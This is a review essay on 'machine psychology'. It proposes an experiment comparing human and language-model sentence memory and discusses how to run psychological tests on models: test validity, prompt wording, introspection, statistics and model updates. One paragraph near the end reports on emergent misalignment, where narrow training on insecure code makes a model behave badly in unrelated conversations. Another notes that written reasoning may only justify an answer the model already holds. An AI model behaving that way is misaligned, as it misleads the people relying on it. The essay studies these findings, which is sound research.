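These controls could be combined to test whether people and a language model recognise sentences in the same way. According to research on distinctive meanings, people may compare a sentence with imperfect memories of earlier ones and confuse it with similar ones. The model may do the same, or it may agree with people only because both are sensitive to how common certain words and meanings are.

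Researchers would write 200 new target sentences of equal length, each with four neighbours. Half the targets would have neighbours with a similar meaning but different words, and the rest would have neighbours that share words but mean something else. Each participant would study 100 sentences and then judge 40 targets as old or new. Half of these targets would have been among the studied sentences. Half of the old targets and half of the new ones would also have had their neighbours studied.

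Across participants, every target would appear in all four conditions, so word frequency and length could not explain a change in memory for the same sentence. Each target would also have its own false-alarm rate with and without neighbours, which the experiment on garden-path sentences and their contexts lacked. For example, if neighbours lowered a target's hit rate from 0.80 to 0.75 and raised its false-alarm rate from 0.10 to 0.30, its d′ would fall from 2.12 to 1.20.

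With 1,000 participants, each target would get 50 judgements per condition. If the true effect of neighbours varied between targets with a standard deviation of 0.4, the measured effects would have a reliability of about 0.5. A perfect model would correlate with these measured effects at about 0.7, and the researchers should judge the language model against that figure.

The researchers would give an openly available chat model the same lists, record the probability it assigns to "old" and "new", and calculate hits and false alarms from these probabilities. As a check on the wording of the question, they would also measure how much having the target on the list lowers its surprisal. Neighbours would probably make both people and the model worse on average, whichever explanation is right, so it is more informative to look at which sentences are most affected. The researchers would fit a baseline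 regression to predict this from word frequency, shared words, distance in meaning and n-gram surprisal, then test it on new targets and topics.

For the paired intervention, another 1,000 people would take the test a day later. In the model, the researchers would add random noise to the stored vectors for the study list. They would use separate sentences to find the amount of noise that lowers the model's average d′ by as much as the delay lowers people's. As a control, they would add enough noise elsewhere in the network to cause the same average drop in d′. They would also train pairs of small networks on the same text, one with noisy memory and one without, and use the surprisal measure to compare them at equal accuracy.

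| Test | If they share only statistics | If they share the mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Which targets suffer most from neighbours | The model adds nothing to the baseline regression | The model improves predictions for new targets |
| Neighbours with similar meanings or shared words | The two kinds may affect people and the model differently | Their relative effects are the same in both |
| A day's delay for people, noisy memory for the model | Different targets suffer, once the baseline is taken into account | The same targets suffer, mainly those with close neighbours |
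| Noise elsewhere in the network | It matches the effect of delay about as well | It matches the effect of delay less well |
| Paired small networks | Both predict people equally well | The one with noisy memory predicts people better |

The results might be mixed. If the model and people confused the same sentences, but delay and noise harmed different sentences in the model than in people, similarity would affect memory in both, but forgetting would work differently. If only shared words affected the model, it would probably be relying on something closer to copying than to memory for meaning.

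## What would a psychology of machines require?

The term "machine psychology" covers two projects. One uses language models to learn about people, for example by predicting reading times from surprisal. The other uses psychological methods to learn about the models. Huff and Ulakçı use the term for both and expect each project to help the other. *Machine Psychology* (Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) uses it only for the study of models.

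Researchers who use a language model to predict human memory and those who study the model itself can draw different conclusions from the same result. People can repeat about seven digits, so a model that repeats 20 without a mistake is a poor guide to human memory, but its perfect score is still a fact about its own memory.

Both projects need sound tests. Lin (2025), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, argues that stronger claims need all the evidence that weaker ones need, and more. To describe a model's personality, researchers need a sound test of it. To simulate people, they also need a match with human data that holds when the wording changes. To explain human thought, they need all of this and evidence about the processes inside the model. A flawed test therefore undermines all three kinds of claim.

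The second project took shape when Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz tested GPT-3 on problems from research on human decision-making. In 2023, they reported that it showed some of the same biases as people. Hagendorff and colleagues, who included Binz and Schulz, then proposed a wider programme that also covered social reasoning, language and learning. They noted that the biases had largely disappeared from newer models. Those models may reason better, or the problems may have been in their training data. By 2025, several research groups had moved from collecting human-like effects to checking whether the tests work on models.

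### Does a human test measure the same thing in a model?

A test is reliable if it gives consistent results and valid if it measures what researchers intend it to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) describes several kinds of evidence for validity. For example, scores should agree with those from tests of similar traits (convergent validity) and be relevant to real-world settings (ecological validity).

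In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. Psychologists had developed these questionnaires for people, with items such as "Women are too easily offended." The models also wrote reference letters for men and women, recommended neighbourhoods to Black and white users who were moving house, and gave advice on moral dilemmas.

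The questionnaire scores correlated with each other much as they do in people. The correlation between sexism and racism, for instance, was 0.47. But the scores did not predict the models' behaviour in the practical tasks. Models with lower racism scores even tended to show more racial bias in their housing recommendations. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt questions may trigger safety training that a request for a letter does not.

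These results are less certain than they look. With only 17 models, a correlation of 0.47 is not quite statistically significant, and many of the models came from the same few families. The practical tasks may also be a poor test. Letters counted as sexist if they used stereotyped words, such as "warm" for women, which is quite different from expressing the hostile beliefs in the questionnaire.

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap with different traits and tasks. Twelve models completed questionnaires on personality and self-control, then five behavioural tasks. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction found in people, when chance would give 50%. The largest Qwen model was an exception, with 82% of its links running in the human direction. Telling the models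 to be agreeable greatly raised their agreeableness scores but hardly changed how often they gave in to a user who disagreed with them.

Tests designed for models may predict their behaviour better. Lin describes one that measures whether a model tends to associate thousands of neutral words with positive or negative ones. Its scores correlated at more than 0.85 with the sentiment of text the models wrote. This is encouraging, but the test scores and the text both reflect the sentiment of the model's word choices, so they are more likely to correlate than a questionnaire and a card game.

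An experimental manipulation can also change its meaning when the participant is a model. In another study that Lin describes, researchers raised the price of a product from $5 to $8 and asked whether a customer would buy it. The model apparently answered as if the higher price meant that competitors' prices had risen too, so purchases at first became more likely as the price went up.

### Rewording and repetition

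Small changes in a prompt can reverse a result. Lin describes a study of moral dilemmas in which many of the models' apparent preferences flipped when researchers relabelled the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)".

When Jung and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, Llama 3.1 8B gave the same answer to only 28% of the racism items, and Qwen 2.5 7B to only 19% of the sexism items. Random choices among five options would match about 20% of the time. Rephrasing the items reduced consistency less. The researchers also gave both versions to 150 Americans, whose answers changed somewhat too, and most of the models were about as consistent as the people. Without this comparison, some ordinary variation would have looked like a defect in the models.

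A model can also have a fixed habit that happens to produce the right answers. Lin describes a test in which a character says something tactless and the participant judges whether the character knew the remark would hurt. Llama 2 70B outperformed both people and GPT-4 because it nearly always answered that the character did not know. When the researchers added stories that implied the character did know, it did not adjust its answers. A test therefore needs items on which the suspected habit gives the wrong answer.

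Lin's companion guide, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025), recommends writing several equivalent versions of each item, which can also reveal whether a model has memorised the item's wording.

Repeating the same prompt is a weaker check. Chat models usually pick each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so repeated answers agree almost perfectly even if the test measures nothing. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because this changes the behaviour under study. For example, a model that answers "yes" 60% of the time at a higher temperature would answer "yes" every time at zero.

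Prompts are easy to write, so researchers may be tempted to try many wordings and report only the ones that work. A researcher who tries 20 independent versions of a test, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, has a 64% chance of getting at least one false positive. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the wording in advance or reporting every version.

### Do a model's answers reflect its own probabilities?

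Hu and Levy found that models' answers to questions about language often disagree with the probabilities those models assign. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, asked whether a model's answers match its own probabilities better than they match another model's. If so, the model might have some access to its internal states, as people seem to when they judge whether a sentence sounds right.

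They used pairs of sentences that differ in grammaticality, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". A model's direct preference comes from the probabilities of the two sentences:

direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

A model's prompted preference comes from the probabilities it gives the answers "1" and "2" when asked which sentence is better English, averaged over both orders of the sentences. Across 21 models, the two preferences never correlated at more than 0.25, even within the same model. Yet both methods usually identified the grammatical sentence.

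A model resembles itself more than it resembles other models, so its answers could match its own probabilities best without any introspection. Song and colleagues therefore compared models with near-copies, such as the same network trained from a different random starting point. A model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted a near-copy's. The same was true when the models chose between two possible next words.

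Felix Binder and others had reached a more favourable conclusion in *Looking Inward* (2024). They trained models to predict their own behaviour in imagined situations, and the models did this better than other models trained on the same facts. But the advantage disappeared when the models had to predict whether a user's hint would sway them. Song and colleagues object that the study did not control for how similar the models were. Both findings can be true, because Binder's models were trained to predict themselves and Song's were not.

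The better measure of what a model can do also depends on the model's size. In the grammar experiment, models with fewer than 70 billion parameters were more accurate when the researchers compared probabilities, while larger ones were more accurate when prompted. However, only the probabilities directly measure a model's predictions of what comes next.

### One subject or a hundred?

A significance test accounts for how much a result might change with a new sample, so researchers have to decide what they are sampling. In human experiments, they usually sample people. *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* (2026) points out that there is no such population for a single released version of a model. Researchers can instead sample prompts, and they can collect as many answers to each prompt as they like.

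Suppose a model rates how memorable 45 sentences are on a scale from 1 to 10. It rates each sentence 100 times after a fitting context and 100 times after an unfitting one. Ratings average 0.3 points higher after fitting contexts. Within each context, the standard deviation of the ratings is 2. When each sentence's 100 ratings in each context are averaged, the effect of context has a standard deviation of 1.5 across sentences.

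If every answer counts as a separate subject, the standard error of the difference is:

√(2²/4,500 + 2²/4,500) ≈ 0.042

If every sentence counts once, it is:

1.5/√45 ≈ 0.22

| What counts as one observation | Observations | Standard error | Difference ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| An answer | 9,000 | 0.042 | 7.1 |
| A sentence | 45 | 0.22 | 1.3 |
| A model | 1 | cannot be calculated | cannot be calculated |

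A ratio above about 2 counts as statistically significant. The effect looks certain in the first analysis, but the second shows that a different set of sentences could easily have produced no effect. Neither analysis provides evidence about other models.

The general formula, which *GYROval* (2026) takes from survey research, is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + ρ × (m − 1)

Here m is the number of answers per prompt and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same prompt. With 100 answers per prompt and a ρ of 0.75, the design effect is about 75. The 4,500 answers in one context therefore estimate the average rating about as precisely as 60 independent answers would. If ρ were 0, each answer would add as much information as an independent one, and if ρ were 1, repeating a prompt would add none.

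In this example, collecting 100 answers per sentence instead of one reduces the standard error of the average rating from 0.30 to 0.26. Reducing it further requires more sentences. Miller found the same problem in a widely used reading test that asks many questions about each passage. Treating the questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.44, but allowing for the shared passages raised it to 1.34.

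The same problem affects the 9,000 GPT-4 ratings that Huff and Ulakçı collected. Their analysis allowed for some sentences getting higher ratings than others, but not for some responding more strongly to context, so it overstated the evidence. Their conclusion may still be right, because a large enough effect would still be detectable under the stricter analysis. In the example above, a difference of 0.9 points instead of 0.3 would still give a ratio of about 4 with one observation per sentence. By 2026 some researchers had adopted a stricter rule. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats all answers to a prompt and its paraphrases as one unit.

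A claim about language models in general needs a sample of models, which is hard to get. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) notes that even different models are not independent. *GYROval* reports that with 11 to 20 models, tests designed to have a 5% false-positive rate can have a rate of 8 to 12%. Some researchers create a sample by giving one model many personas, but the result may then depend on which personas they chose. Retraining a network from different random starting points gives a real population, but this is practical only for small networks.

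When researchers ask one model the same question a hundred times, they get a hundred answers from one subject. Those answers can support a conclusion about that model if the prompts are varied enough.

### What if the model changes?

Researchers who repeat an experiment on a chatbot may be testing a different system under the same name, whereas those who repeat a human experiment recruit new people from much the same population. Lin warns that GPT-4 in March may respond quite differently from GPT-4 in September. If the results differ, researchers cannot easily tell whether the first result was a fluke or the model changed. An unannounced update during a study causes the same confusion if one condition is run before it and the other after.

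Some updates make little difference. GPT-3.5's scores on a standard personality questionnaire were stable over about four months and across two versions. But researchers can check whether an update made a difference only while they have access to both versions, and companies withdraw old ones.

Good records can help later researchers identify which version of a model was used, but they don't make that version available. Huff and Ulakçı reported that they used GPT-4 from June 2023, and Hu and Levy published the times of their requests to OpenAI's models. Researchers can download an open model and keep it indefinitely, so they could run each experiment on one alongside the commercial model. If the open model still gave the original result years later and the commercial one did not, the procedure would probably not be the cause of the change.

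### Is the model failing, or the test?

Psychologists and linguists distinguish competence, which is what someone knows or can do, from performance, which is what they do on a particular occasion. A person who understands arithmetic still sometimes makes mistakes. The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that to compare people and machines fairly, researchers must carefully control the conditions under which both perform.

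The linguist Roni Katzir doubts that the distinction between competence and performance applies to language models. People can often correct a mistake if they have more time, but more time does not change a model's next-word probabilities. Katzir therefore attributes a model's errors to its competence. Hu and Levy suggest instead that the probabilities represent competence and the prompted answers performance. They point out that models often correct their errors after seeing examples or writing out their reasoning, so extra resources can help them too. But Song and colleagues found that large models judged grammar more accurately when prompted, which is hard to reconcile with this proposal because the models' performance would exceed their competence.

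Tests can hide abilities. In 2025, researchers concluded from failures on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi that reasoning models face fundamental barriers. Solving the Tower of Hanoi means moving a stack of discs from one peg to another, which takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n discs. Ten discs need 1,023 moves and 15 need 32,767, so a model that has to write out every move can run out of space. A critic made this objection and added that the models lost marks for failing to solve unsolvable items in another of the puzzles.

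Wording can have the same effect. GPT-4 gave noncommittal answers when researchers asked whether a character knew something, but it answered correctly when they asked whether the character was more likely to know it or not. In Clark and colleagues' study of memorability, Llama sometimes wrote computer code when the prompt asked for a rating. The researchers excluded Llama's results, which was fairer than scoring them as poor predictions of memory.

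The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe two forms of anthropocentric bias. One is to overlook obstacles in a test that prevent a model from using an ability it has. The other is to deny that a model has an ability because it works differently from people. For example, a Transformer may find the subject of a long sentence by searching all the earlier words at once. People probably don't do this, but the model has still found the subject. The difference is a good reason to reject the model as an explanation of human errors, but not to deny that it has the ability.

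### Can behaviour alone settle it?

Hagendorff and colleagues defend the study of behaviour in its own right. Users encounter a model's behaviour, not its internal vectors, and outside researchers can test commercial models whose workings are secret. The method requires a task on which a model with a given ability should respond differently from a model without it. But the designer has to think of every other way to produce the right response, and networks often find ways that nobody expected.

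Examining a model's internals can reveal processes that its output does not show. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, which looks like deliberation. Shah and colleagues cite evidence that a network's internal vectors can contain information about the answer before the model writes any of this text. The written steps may therefore justify the answer more than they produce it. But a network may hold information without using it, so researchers would have to alter the vectors and see whether the answer changed.

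Another case is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* concludes, as its title states, that the training draws on something already in the model, whereas behaviour alone would suggest that the training had created a new character.

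Behavioural tests can be enough to predict what a model will do if they resemble the situations in which people will use it. For example, the reference letters are a better guide to a model's future letters than a questionnaire is. Claims about how a model produces its behaviour also need evidence from inside the model, which most outside researchers can for now get only from open models.

### Do psychological words apply to models?

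Some researchers object to describing models with words like "personality" or "anxiety". Their reasons, according to Hagendorff and colleagues, include that the underlying mechanisms differ from those in people and that the words can mislead the public about what the machines can do.

Lin also argues that a test can measure an attribute only if the attribute exists and causes the score. Human anxiety presupposes a lasting self and a body that threats can harm, and nobody has established that current models have either. A stable score does not show that a test measures anxiety. A fever thermometer in boiling water, for example, gives a stable reading because it has reached the top of its scale.

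Hagendorff and colleagues reply that psychological words are useful even when they correspond to no particular part of a network. Futrell and Mahowald argue much the same about people's beliefs. As a compromise, Lin proposes defining "computational analogs" that keep a concept's role in a theory but drop its assumptions about experience. An analog of anxiety might consist of more hedging and negative language, without implying that the model feels threatened.

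Usefulness is a reasonable defence of applying psychological terms to models, but some terms may not be useful. Calling a model agreeable should help predict when it will give in to a user, but in Han and colleagues' experiments it mostly did not. Terms that psychologists define by what happens in an experiment are easier to apply to models. For example, researchers can measure proactive interference from old information without assuming anything about what the model experiences, and then investigate whether it has the same cause as in people.
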